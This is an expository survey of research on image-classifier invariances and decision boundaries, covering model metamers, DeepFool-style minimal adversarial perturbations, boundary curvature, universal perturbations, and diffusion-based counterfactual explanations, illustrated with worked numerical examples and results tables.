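A row of pixels shows why smoothing helps. If a network keeps every second pixel of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, it gets 0, 0, 0, the same as it would from a black row. If it first averages neighbouring pixels, it gets 0.5 throughout, the same as it would from a grey row. The stripes are then a metamer of grey instead of black, which is closer to how a person sees fine stripes from a distance.

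Adversarial training also made the speech networks' metamers more recognisable, especially when the perturbations changed the cochleagram instead of the sound wave. But resistance to adversarial examples doesn't by itself make metamers recognisable. The smoothed version of AlexNet was about as resistant as another version whose first stage imitated the visual cortex, yet people recognised the smoothed version's metamers much more often. Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, the correlation between resistance and recognition was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. The networks that best predicted brain responses did not reliably have more recognisable metamers either.

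### Do other networks recognise the metamers?

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. In the two-sensor eye example, suppose a second eye records p1 + p2 and p1 + p3. The light (1, 1, 1) still gives (2, 2), but (2, 0, 2) now gives (2, 4). The second eye can distinguish the two lights, so only the first has this invariance.

Real networks gave similar results. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50, but did better on those from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 layers of image networks, how well people recognised a layer's metamers correlated strongly with how well other networks did. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the mismatch with people comes from idiosyncratic invariances, those peculiar to one network.

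Each person may have idiosyncratic invariances too. Researchers can't make metamers for an individual brain, because they would need access to its internal responses. Feather and colleagues argue against this possibility because changes to training and architecture greatly reduced the networks' idiosyncrasies. But that shows only that a recognition system can have fewer idiosyncrasies, so the comparison with individual people remains untested.

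### Matching several networks at once

If each network has its own invariances, an image that matches several networks at once should be more recognisable. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by optimising an image for ten steps on one network, then ten on the next, and repeating the cycle 4,000 times. They used layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

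Metamers matched to a group of four convolutional networks, or to three adversarially trained ones, remained recognisable even when generated from the late layers, but metamers for standard vision transformers did not. Metamers for adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other networks often failed to recognise them.

Lukas and colleagues report that about 25 other networks recognised late-layer metamers optimised for several networks with an average accuracy of 42%, compared with less than 20% in most of their previous experiments. This supports the idea that idiosyncratic invariances cause much of the problem. But they did not test a group of human participants, and the strong correlation between human and network recognition came from metamers made for a single network. Optimising for several networks favours images that preserve what the networks have in common, which might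 include patterns that people don't use.

The two-sensor eyes suggest another reason for the improvement. A light that matches (1, 1, 1) for both eyes must satisfy p1 + p2 = 2, p2 + p3 = 2 and p1 + p3 = 2, and the only solution is (1, 1, 1). Similarly, each added network adds conditions that the image must meet, which can force it closer to the reference even if the networks share no understanding of objects. Comparing a group of different networks with a single network that has as many activations to match would help separate these explanations.

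Accuracy averaged 48% for early layers, lower than the 55% for middle layers. This is surprising, because early layers usually retain most of the image, and people easily recognised the early-layer metamers that Feather and colleagues made. The optimisation may not have matched all the early-layer targets closely, so the scores may partly reflect how well the optimisation worked.

### Testing people in other ways

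The result also depends on how people view the images. In *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, Harrington and Deza (2022) generated images to match originals in the second-to-last layer of two ResNet-50s, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. Twelve people then tried to tell these images from the originals at different distances from the centre of their gaze.

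People could tell the standard network's images apart almost perfectly at every distance from the centre of gaze. With the adversarially trained network's images, their performance fell to near chance as the images moved further into peripheral vision. The lower precision of peripheral vision can't fully explain this drop, because the standard network's images remained easy to distinguish. A metamer that looks wrong when viewed directly can therefore be almost indistinguishable from the original at the edge of vision.

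In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) used people's responses to guide the search itself. Their method starts from a photograph and changes it until people begin to notice, using directions of change from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. To find these directions, they computed Gram matrices for 1,000 photographs at an early, a middle and a late layer. They then used independent component analysis, which separates data into statistically independent patterns of variation, to find three important components per layer. Finally, they used gradient descent to change a photograph's value on one component while keeping the others as constant as possible.

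Eight people saw the original and the altered image in random order, then a third image identical to one of them, and said which it matched. The program made the change smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after one error. The change therefore settles around the size at which a person has a 50% chance of giving two correct answers in a row. If p is the chance of one correct answer, then p² = 0.5, so p is about 71%.

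People needed larger changes to notice a difference in the early-layer components than in the middle or late ones. The components have different scales in different layers, so Kamao and colleagues also compared the altered images with the originals using four measures of image difference. All four gave the same overall result. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early layers are less well aligned with human vision than its later layers.

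Feather and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the best results at early layers, but they measured a different kind of mismatch. They looked for differences that people notice and the network ignores, while Kamao and colleagues measured how much the network's activations can change before people notice a difference. A system that copies every pixel would do perfectly in Feather and colleagues' recognition test, but it would also register changes too small for people to see. Early layers are closer to such a system.

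Kamao and colleagues describe their search as a direct way to explore human metamers, but the network still determines where they search. Because they use only three components per layer, the results can't show how people respond to other kinds of change.

### Metamers for graph networks

A graph neural network takes nodes connected by links, such as research papers connected by citations. Each node has a list of features, and each layer combines a node's features with those of its neighbours. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested six architectures on five datasets. They kept the links fixed, started from random features and matched the first layer's activations.

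For a standard graph convolutional network on the Cora citation dataset, the new features had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 to the originals, but 96% of the nodes kept their predicted class. On the PubMed dataset, the similarity was 0.22 and almost every node kept its class.

Some of this invariance follows from the size of the layers. If a node's combined input has d features and the layer responds to r independent directions near that input, small changes in the other d − r directions have almost no effect. With 500 features and a layer of 16 units, r is at most 16, which leaves at least 484 such directions. Consistent with this, metamers resembled their references more closely when Xu and colleagues made the layer wider. Metamers also resembled their references more closely after adversarial training, and less closely when they came from deeper layers.

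Xu and colleagues describe these networks as excessively invariant compared with people, but nobody judged the graphs. They used cosine similarity in place of human judgement because people can't easily interpret long lists of features. Their score combines the similarity S with the share M of nodes that keep their class:

S·M + (1 − S)(1 − M)

When M is close to 1, the score is almost equal to S. A network that correctly ignores hundreds of irrelevant words would therefore get a low score. The results are good evidence of how much the features can change, but they are not good evidence that the networks should have responded to those changes.

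Xu and colleagues also tried changing the links while keeping the features fixed. The resulting graphs were structurally very similar to the originals, but only about 80% of the nodes kept their class. They suggest that structural metamers don't exist for the two architectures they tested. This is too strong as a general conclusion, because a ring of six nodes and two separate triangles give the same activations in an ordinary graph network if every node has the same features. In both graphs, every node has two identical neighbours. The search may have failed because links are either present or absent, which makes them hard to optimise in small steps.

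The preprint tests whether metamers carry over between architectures by training each architecture on the feature metamers of the others. Accuracy on the original PubMed test data was 71% to 78%, compared with 76% to 78% after training on the original features. The preprint describes a dramatic loss of accuracy for one architecture, but these scores don't show one. Nor do they show that the networks share invariances, because the original links remained in place and can help to predict a node's class.

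### How much depends on the optimisation?

Feather and colleagues tried several optimisation methods, which changed how the metamers looked, but people still recognised them poorly. Differences in how closely the activations matched didn't predict which metamers people recognised. These checks make it unlikely that failed optimisation produced the main result.

A metamer's activations match the original's closely but not exactly, so a late layer may retain weak traces of an object that its metamer fails to reproduce. AlexNet's logits similarly retained traces of colour, which Dosovitskiy and Brox were able to recover. The network would then be nearly insensitive to the difference between the object and its metamer, but would not have discarded the information completely.

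The starting point of the search also affects which metamers it finds. The reference photograph is one of its own metamers, and slightly altered versions that people easily recognise may be others. Noise-like images vastly outnumber photographs, so a search from white noise is more likely to end at a noise-like metamer. One unrecognisable metamer is enough to reveal an invariance that people lack, if the network's responses to it and to the reference match closely enough. But the proportion of metamers that people recognise applies only to those this search finds, which may not be typical of the full set.

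This problem could affect comparisons between networks the most. Gradient descent might find recognisable metamers more easily in one network than in another, even if both have equally many. Feather and colleagues know of no reason to expect this, but they can't rule it out. Adversarial training had a large effect across several architectures and in both images and speech, so its effect is harder to explain this way than a small difference between two networks would be.

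## Measuring the distance to the decision boundary

A model metamer can differ greatly from its reference while the network's response stays almost the same. The opposite measurement looks for the smallest change that alters the network's prediction. The objective is then the size of the change r, under the condition that the altered input lies on the decision boundary:

minimise ‖r‖ such that the two highest class scores are equal at x + r

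The solution is the minimal perturbation of x, and its length is the distance from x to the boundary. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

### The exact answer for a linear classifier

Suppose a classifier has two classes and the gap between their scores is g(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant. The boundary is the set of inputs where g is zero. Since g changes fastest along w, the shortest route to the boundary runs in that direction or directly against it:

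r = −g(x)·w / ‖w‖²

This change has length |g(x)|/‖w‖. In the small example network, the gap at (2, 1) was 1 and its gradient was (−1, 3), so the distance is 1/√10 ≈ 0.32, as found earlier.

With more than two classes, the program computes the distance to the boundary with each other class and takes the shortest. The nearest boundary may not be the one with the class that has the second-highest score. Suppose class B's score is 1 below the top score and the gradient of that gap has length 0.5, while class C's score is 3 below and the gradient of its gap has length 3. Dividing each gap by the length of its gradient gives a distance of 2 to the boundary with B and 1 to the boundary with C.

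The formula also explains how the distance can be short even when no single pixel matters much. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, the gap is 1, and raising any pixel by 1 narrows the gap by 0.01. Closing the gap by changing one pixel alone would require raising it by 100. Raising every pixel by 0.01 also closes the gap, and the length of that change is only 1. Minimal perturbations therefore tend to be faint changes across the whole image, and they need not form a feature a person would recognise.

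### DeepFool step by step

The boundaries of a deep network are curved, so the linear formula isn't exact. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply it repeatedly:

1. Compute the class scores and their gradients at the current point, which at first is the original image.
2. Use them to approximate the boundary with each other class by a flat one.
3. Pick the nearest of these flat boundaries.
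4. Move to the closest point on it.
5. If the network still predicts the original class, go back to step 1.
6. Add up all the moves and multiply the total by 1.02, to make sure that the point ends up just past the boundary.

With two classes, this is a version of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

If g(x) = x1² + x2² − 1, the boundary is a circle of radius 1 around the origin. At the starting point (2, 0), g is 3 and its gradient is (4, 0), so the first move has length 3/4.

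| Step | x1 | g | Length of gradient | Length of move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.5625 | 2.5 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 1.025 | 0.0506 | 2.05 | 0.0247 |
| 4 | 1.0003 | 0.0006 | 2.0006 | 0.0003 |

The second coordinate stays at 0 and the point approaches (1, 0), which is a distance of 1 from the start. DeepFool's final multiplication by 1.02 raises its distance estimate to about 1.02.

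DeepFool finds the nearest boundary point here because the circle is symmetrical. The gradient of g points directly away from the centre, so every move follows the same straight line, which is the shortest route to the circle.

### Why DeepFool overestimates the distance

On most boundaries, the gradient at the starting point doesn't follow the shortest route, and DeepFool never corrects its earlier moves. Let g(x) = x1·x2, whose boundary consists of the two axes. The nearest boundary point to (2, 1) is (2, 0), at a distance of 1. But the gradient at (2, 1) is (1, 2), so the first move lowers x1 as well as x2:

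(2, 1) → (1.6, 0.2) → (1.575, 0.003) → (1.575, 0.000)

The endpoint is about 1.09 from the start, which is 9% too far.

Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, identify two faults. DeepFool can stop well past the boundary, and its total change often doesn't meet the boundary at a right angle, as a minimal perturbation must wherever the boundary is smooth. Their correction runs DeepFool until the prediction changes, computes the gradient w of the score gap at the endpoint, and keeps only the part of the total change that lies along w:

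x_new = x0 + [(x_end − x0)·w / ‖w‖²]·w

If the network gives x_new the original class, the method runs DeepFool again from there. In the example, the total change is (−0.425, −1) and the gradient at the endpoint is vertical. Keeping only the vertical part gives (0, −1), which leads to the correct point, (2, 0).

The correction made a large difference on real networks. The table gives median distances, with pixel values between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10 is a set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes.

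| Network | Data | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 1.36 | 0.80 |

Most of the error came from the direction of DeepFool's change. In a separate test on a Wide ResNet, searching back along that change for the exact boundary crossing reduced the distance estimate only from 0.19 to 0.16, while SuperDeepFool reached 0.09 with the same search. On a ResNet-18, the cosine similarity between DeepFool's change and the gradient at its endpoint was 0.14, an angle of about 82 degrees. SuperDeepFool raised the similarity to 0.72, still short of the ideal value of 1.

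Errors this large can distort comparisons between networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max pooling. DeepFool's median distance was 0.90 with pooling and 0.40 without, so pooling appeared to more than double the distance. SuperDeepFool's medians were 0.21 and 0.16, so pooling increased the distance by about a third.

Even a change that meets the boundary at a right angle may not be the shortest. For example, the boundary of g(x) = x2 − x1² is a parabola. At the starting point (0, 2), the gradient points straight up, so DeepFool moves straight down to (0, 0), a distance of 2. This route meets the parabola at a right angle, so the correction leaves it unchanged, but the boundary point (1.22, 1.5) is 1.32 from the start.

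The boundary is no further away than any crossing a method finds, but a nearer crossing may exist. On a network trained to resist perturbations of handwritten digits, for example, SuperDeepFool found a median distance of 1.37 using 52 gradient computations per image, while another method, ALMA, found 1.26 using 1,000. Both figures are upper bounds, because computing the exact distance for a deep network is generally infeasible.

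### How close ordinary images are to a boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided each image's distance to the decision boundary by the length of the image's vector of pixel values, then averaged the results over each test set, or over the validation images for ImageNet.

| Network | Data | Average distance, as a share of image length |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 20% |
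| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 3.0% |
| Network in Network (NiN) | CIFAR-10 | 2.3% |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.27% |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.19% |

If an image's pixel values are typically around 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change of 0.19% is about a quarter of one brightness level per value. Because distances are never negative, at most half the images can be more than twice the average distance from the decision boundary, so a few unusually close images can't account for the low average.

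The later measurements gave even shorter distances. A 224×224-pixel colour image, the usual input to a ResNet-50, contains 150,528 values. If the median change of 0.09 were spread evenly over them, each would change by about 0.06 of a brightness level, and saving the image with whole-number brightness levels would erase the change. In the same study, images were hardly further from the vision transformer's boundaries than from those of the convolutional network tested on the same data. All these figures are upper bounds, so we can safely conclude that ordinary images lie close to a boundary, but a large DeepFool distance would be weak evidence that an image is far from one.

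A network can classify ordinary images well even when they lie close to its decision boundary. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to track distances during training. They illustrate the result with a convolutional network trained on small greyscale pictures of clothing. The average distance rose sharply after the first pass through the training data, then fell over the following passes, even as the network made fewer errors on test images. Training and test images were about equally close to the boundary, and misclassified images were closer than correctly classified ones.

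The improvement on test images is evidence against overfitting as the cause of the fall. A lack of capacity is also unlikely, because the same architectures kept much larger distances under adversarial training. Mickisch and colleagues do not identify the cause. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because DeepFool's error may change as the boundary changes during training.

A minimal perturbation also does not show how the network represents the appearance of a class. In one of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' examples, a tiny change to a photograph of a whale switches the prediction from "whale" to "turtle". The photograph still shows a whale, and the distance measures the smallest change needed to switch the prediction.

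### Measuring each band of frequencies separately

Measuring the distance is more informative when the search is restricted in which changes it may make. In the example network, the point (2, 1) reaches the boundary when x2 alone changes by 0.33 or when x1 alone changes by 1. These distances show that the score gap depends three times as strongly on x2 as on x1.

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied the same idea to images. They restricted DeepFool's changes to one narrow band of frequencies at a time and measured the distance to the decision boundary within each band.

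The first test of the approach used artificial data with a known right answer. Each example had 100 dimensions, but only one direction carried information about the class, and the rest was random noise.

| Allowed changes | Median distance |
|---|---|
| Along the informative direction | 2.5 |
| In any direction perpendicular to it | 12.4 |
| In three random dimensions | 27.9 |
| In three random dimensions perpendicular to the informative direction | 102 |

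The network had placed its boundary mainly across the informative direction. The last two rows show a weakness of the method. Three random dimensions usually overlap slightly with the informative direction, so the distance within them is much shorter than in three purely uninformative dimensions. If the chosen bands don't roughly match the features a network uses, every band will contain a little of each feature and the distances will look similar across bands.

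For a LeNet trained on MNIST and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, distances were short at low frequencies and long at high ones. For a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, they were more even across frequencies. To test whether the architecture alone produced these patterns, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every training image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the pattern largely reversed, so it must depend on the data.

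They then filtered the CIFAR-10 images to keep only the lower half of the frequencies in each dimension. For a DenseNet-121 trained on the filtered images, the distance to the decision boundary was much longer at high frequencies, but accuracy on the original images was only about 3% lower. The network trained on the original images classified only 27% of the filtered images correctly, so it must have relied on high frequencies. This evidence doesn't depend on how accurately DeepFool measures distance.

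A few more rounds of training on filtered images made the original network insensitive to high frequencies as well. A decision boundary across a feature therefore seems to last only while the training data contain that feature.

A short distance in one band shows that the network uses something in that band, but the band may contain many patterns, and the distance doesn't identify which of them matters. A band with a long distance may still contain useful information. For example, the digit images may contain useful high-frequency details that LeNet never learned to use.

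### Are the regions of a class connected?

The distance from an image describes only the nearest part of the boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, investigated whether all the inputs that a network assigns to one class form a single connected region or many separate islands. They looked for a path between two inputs of the same predicted class:

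1. Take the midpoint between the two inputs.
2. If the network gives the midpoint a different class, move it back into the original class with the smallest change possible.
3. Join the midpoint to both inputs with straight lines, and check the predictions at sampled points along them.
4. If any point has the wrong class, repeat the procedure on each half.

The experiment used CaffeNet, ImageNet and three kinds of input pairs, with 1,000 pairs of each kind. In the first kind, both inputs were photographs that the network assigned to the same class. In the other two, the second input was a photograph from another class or random noise, altered until the network gave it the first photograph's class. The procedure always found a path between the two inputs. A photograph that CaffeNet labels "puma" is therefore connected to altered noise that it also labels "puma".

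This is good evidence of connectedness but not proof, because the procedure checks only some pairs of inputs and some points on each path. Connectedness is also less surprising in high dimensions. On a line, a stretch of class B separates the stretches of class A on either side of it, but in a plane a path can often go around B. An image has many thousands of dimensions, which give a path many more ways around.

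The regions aren't convex, so a straight line between two points in the same region can leave it. A random mixture of two images from the same region stayed in it about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually left it.

*Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) counts separate regions within low-dimensional parts of the input space. It finds that the count correlates with the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on training data and on new data. Finding several regions doesn't contradict Fawzi and colleagues, because a single connected region can appear as separate pieces in a low-dimensional slice, just as a straight line can cross both arms of a horseshoe.

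*Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) presents evidence that classifiers' decision regions are simply connected, which is a stronger property than being connected. In a simply connected region, any loop can shrink to a point without leaving the region. A ring is connected but not simply connected, because a loop around its hole can't shrink to a point. The paper uses moves similar to DeepFool's to bring points back into the right class.

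### Flat and curved directions

At the boundary point nearest to an image, one direction leads straight across the boundary, and all the perpendicular directions run along it. Fawzi and colleagues measured how much the boundary curves in each direction v that runs along it:

κ = vᵀHv / (‖v‖²·‖∇g‖)

Here g is the score gap and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. H describes how the gradient changes from point to point. A curvature of zero means the boundary is flat in that direction. For the circle in the DeepFool example, H multiplies every vector by 2 and the gradient at (1, 0) has length 2, so the curvature is 1, which is one divided by the circle's radius.

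A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which leaves 3,071 independent directions along the decision boundary. Near 1,000 of these images, the computed curvature of the boundary was close to zero in the large majority of directions for both LeNet and NiN.

The few strongly curved directions were similar for different images. Fawzi and colleagues used 100 training images to find the directions with the most curvature in common, and LeNet's boundary was also strongly curved in these directions near images they had not used. Adding noise to images only in the 200 most curved shared directions changed LeNet's predictions much more often than adding noise only in the remaining directions.

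They also measured how much of various changes lay within these 200 directions, as a share of the length of each change.

| Type of change | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

We would expect the value for random noise by chance, since √(200/3,072) is about 0.26. Squaring the values gives shares that add up to 1 over all directions. For LeNet, the 200 directions contain about 41% of an adversarial perturbation and 6% of random noise. These directions are clearly important, but most of the adversarial perturbation lies outside them.

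The difference between two images lies almost entirely outside the curved directions. This fits the finding that mixtures of two images from the same region usually keep their class, even though mixing changes the pixels far more than an adversarial perturbation does.

The most strongly curved directions looked like small patches of stripes. They show what kind of pattern the network is sensitive to, but a patch of stripes doesn't correspond to an object or a part of one.

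*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses a less local measure, the volume of a layer of points around the boundary. Comparing layers of different thickness might also give a measure of curvature, but the paper leaves that to future work.

### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single small change that alters a network's predictions for most images. Minimal perturbations are specific to one image, so it isn't obvious why a universal one should exist. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) explains that the decision boundary is curved along directions that images share.

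Suppose an image lies inside a circular boundary of radius R, at a distance of 1 from the nearest boundary point. A move at right angles to the shortest route reaches the circle after

√(R² − (R − 1)²) = √(2R − 1)

This distance is 7 for a gently curved boundary with R = 25 and about 2.6 for a more strongly curved one with R = 4. If the boundary were straight, the move would run parallel to it and never cross. So if the boundary curves around many images in the same direction, a single change in that direction can take all of them across it, even if their minimal perturbations are different.

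Universal perturbations could also arise with flat boundaries if the minimal perturbations of many images lay close to a few shared directions. But a change that moves one image towards a flat boundary can move an image on the other side away from it. With a linear classifier and two equally common classes, a fixed change can alter the predictions for at most half the images. A boundary that curves around an image doesn't have this limitation, because the image can cross it by moving in either direction.

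To test the curvature explanation, the researchers found the directions in which LeNet's boundary curved most strongly around 100 CIFAR-10 images. They then drew random changes from the space these directions span. Each change was a fifth as long as the random noise needed to alter most predictions, but it altered the predictions for nearly 85% of the validation images. An earlier algorithm for finding universal perturbations did about equally well but needed at least 2,000 images. Under the flat explanation, random changes drawn from the main directions of the minimal perturbations should work well, but they were less effective.

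These results strongly support the curvature explanation for LeNet, a small network even by 2017 standards. For larger ImageNet networks, the evidence comes mainly from cross-sections of the boundary. In CaffeNet, the boundary curved strongly around images in the direction of a universal perturbation but was much flatter in random directions, even though the algorithm that found the perturbation doesn't use curvature.

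The space of curved directions contains many different universal perturbations, and two chosen at random had a cosine similarity below 0.1. This helps explain why retraining a network on some universal perturbations gives it little protection against others. Different networks also share some of these directions. In most of the examples shown for VGG-16, the boundary curved around the images in a direction computed from CaffeNet. This may be why a universal perturbation made for one network often works on another.

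## Realistic changes that flip a prediction

The smallest perturbation that flips a prediction is often too faint to see. A counterfactual has to flip the prediction with a change that a person can see and name, such as raising the corners of a mouth to turn "not smiling" into "smiling". *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) defines a counterfactual as the smallest semantically meaningful change that achieves a desired output.

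### Three requirements in one objective

A counterfactual should reach the target class, stay close to the original and look plausible. A single objective can combine the three:

x* = arg min [λ_c·L(f(x), y') + λ_d·D(x, x0) + λ_r·R(x)]

Here x0 is the original image and y' is the target class. L is large when the classifier f gives the target class a low probability, D measures the distance from the original, and R penalises unrealistic images.

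In the small example network, the boundary point nearest to (2, 1) was (2.1, 0.7). If x2 is 1 in every real input, the nearest realistic boundary point is (3, 1), where both logits are 4. This point is 1 away from the original input, while (2.1, 0.7) is only 0.32 away.

To see the effect of the weights, let L be −log p(B) and D be the squared distance, with λ_d = 1 and x2 fixed at 1.

| λ_c | Endpoint | Probability of B |
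|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2.6, 1) | 40% |
| 4 | (3, 1) | 50% |
| 8 | (3.5, 1) | 62% |

If λ_c is too low, the prediction stays the same, and if it is too high, the input changes more than necessary. Raising λ_d has the opposite effect to raising λ_c. The weight λ_r determines how close x2 stays to 1, and with λ_r = 0 the input moves towards (2.1, 0.7) again.

A realistic counterfactual identifies a plausible change that would flip the prediction, but that change may not involve the feature to which the network is most sensitive. The example network is more sensitive to x2, but its realistic counterfactual changes only x1.

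### One photograph through DiME

In *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) introduced DiME, one of the first methods to use a diffusion model for this purpose. The diffusion model replaces the penalty R, because each denoising step moves the image towards the kind of photograph the model has learned to produce. They tested DiME on CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 face photographs labelled with 40 attributes.

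Suppose the original shows an unsmiling face and the target is "smiling".

1. Add noise to the photograph until the fine detail disappears but the coarse structure remains. DiME adds as much noise as the diffusion model removes in 60 of its 200 steps.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient on a clean image, which in the first round is the original photograph.
3. Remove one step of noise, and shift the result against the gradient, towards "smiling".
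4. Remove all the remaining noise from a copy, without guidance. This copy is the clean image for the next round.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise remains.
6. If the classifier still predicts "not smiling", start again with a larger λ_c. DiME tries 8, 10 and 15.
7. Compare the finished image with the original.

The update in step 3 is

z_(t−1) = μ(z_t) − Σ(z_t)·∇L + noise

where z_t is the current noisy image, μ(z_t) is the diffusion model's estimate of a slightly cleaner one, and Σ(z_t) is the variance of that estimate. The loss includes two closeness terms, one for differences in network features and one for differences in pixels. Because each step draws fresh noise, several runs on one photograph produce different counterfactuals.

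### Why the classifier needs a clean image

Most classifiers learn only from clean photographs, so their gradients on noisy images are a poor guide, although running the classifier directly on the noisy image would be simpler. Jeanneret and colleagues compared several kinds of guidance on a small set of faces.

| Guidance | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None, only denoising | 8.6% |
| Gradient on the noisy image | 19.7% |
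| Gradient on the original photograph at every step | 70.0% |
| Gradient on a new clean image at every step (DiME) | 97.9% |

The original photograph is clean, but its gradient doesn't reflect the changes already made, and the results were also much less realistic. The first row also shows that the diffusion model changed some predictions without any information from the classifier.

DiME's clean images take a lot of computation. The first needs 59 more denoising steps, the second 58, and so on. With the 60 guided steps, this adds up to 1,830 runs of the diffusion model, consistent with the roughly 1,800 that Jeanneret and colleagues report.

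Backpropagating through all these steps would take too much memory, so DiME uses the formula for adding noise instead:

z = √α·x + √(1−α)·ε

Here x is the clean image, ε is random noise and α falls as the noise increases. With ε fixed, a change of 1 in z corresponds to a change of 1/√α in x. DiME therefore divides the gradient for the clean image by √α to get the gradient for the noisy one.

The same researchers took a different approach with ACE. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, optimised the photograph's pixels directly, as an adversarial attack does, but placed a filter F before the classifier:

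x* = arg min [L(f(F(x)), y') + λ_d·D(x, x0)]

F adds a little noise and uses the diffusion model to remove it. This tends to erase faint adversarial patterns, so they do little to lower the loss, while natural-looking changes survive. The filter takes only a few denoising steps, so backpropagating through them is practical.

The filter can also alter details unrelated to the prediction, such as hair. ACE therefore masks the areas that changed most, regenerates the image there and restores the original pixels elsewhere. The whole procedure needs about 500 runs of the diffusion model.

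Later methods estimate the clean image in one step. A diffusion model predicts the noise in an image, and solving the noise formula for x with this prediction ε̂ gives

x̂ = (z − √(1−α)·ε̂) / √α

This is fast but inaccurate. When *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) used it in place of DiME's repeated denoising, the flip rate on CelebA smiles fell from 97% to 55%, and the images became far less realistic.

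### Four methods from 2026

**MaskDiME** makes the one-step estimate usable by strengthening the guidance and limiting where it applies. Multiplying the gradient by 8 raised the flip rate to 100% but left visible artefacts, so MaskDiME uses a mask that allows changes only in and immediately around the pixels with the largest classifier gradients, which make up 5% of the image for smiles. It recalculates this mask at every step so that the editable area can follow the mouth as it changes shape. The classifier's gradient fades as the clean image it receives approaches the target class, so a second, smaller mask limits the changes in that image. MaskDiME is over 30 times faster than DiME.

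**C-VCE** changes concepts instead of following a classifier's gradient pixel by pixel. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a diffusion model trained with an internal layer of labelled concepts, such as "smiling" and "young". A user switches "smiling" from 0 to 1, and the diffusion model redraws the face to match. A classifier's gradient determines only where the image may change. Compared with L-DVCE, a diffusion method that uses classifier gradients to make the change, C-VCE altered pixels 31% less on average but flipped the prediction slightly less often (97.9% against 99.8%).

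**FiRe** (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the amount of noise constant. DiME's early steps have enough noise for large changes but tend to spread them across the image, while its later steps keep changes local but may allow too few. FiRe mixes 60% of the photograph with 40% noise and updates this mixture up to 15 times. After each update, a separate model predicts a clean image in one step, and the process stops once the target class has a probability of at least 85%. On higher-resolution faces, reducing the noise to 20% lowered the flip rate from 99.9% to 87.3%, while increasing it to 80% left the flip rate at 99.9% but made the images less realistic.

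FiRe is about three times faster than MaskDiME, not counting the time needed to train the clean-image model, which was about 20 hours on four graphics processors for CelebA. MaskDiME can use an existing diffusion model.

**CLEAR** uses a flow model, which learns a velocity that carries noise towards real images. It works on a compressed version of the image, and this saves computation. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, found that the classifier's guidance u often points partly against the velocity v. CLEAR splits u into a part parallel to v and a part perpendicular to it. When the parallel part opposes v, CLEAR removes a share β of it:

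β = −cos(u, v) / 0.5, limited to values between 0 and 1

For v = (1, 0) and u = (−7, 24), the cosine is −0.28, so β is 0.56 and the guidance becomes about (−3.1, 24). Removing all of the opposing part reduced the flip rate from 99.6% to 95.6%. Keeping all of it made the images less realistic. CLEAR is 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME, but this doesn't show whether CLEAR is slower than FiRe, because the two tests used different image sizes.

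### What the scores measure

The flip rate is the share of counterfactuals that the classifier assigns to the target class. Closeness can be measured as the pixel difference between the original and the counterfactual or, for faces, as their similarity according to a face-recognition network. Another measure uses a separate network to detect labelled attributes and counts how many changed.

The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It compares the distribution of a network's features in the counterfactuals with their distribution in real photographs. For a single feature with means m1 and m2 and standard deviations s1 and s2, it would be

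(m1 − m2)² + (s1 − s2)²

Lower values are better. The table gives results for smiles on CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution version of CelebA.

| | DiME | ACE | MaskDiME | FiRe | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 97.0% | 95.0% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Face similarity | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Attributes changed | 2.63 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.30 |
| FID | 18.1 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
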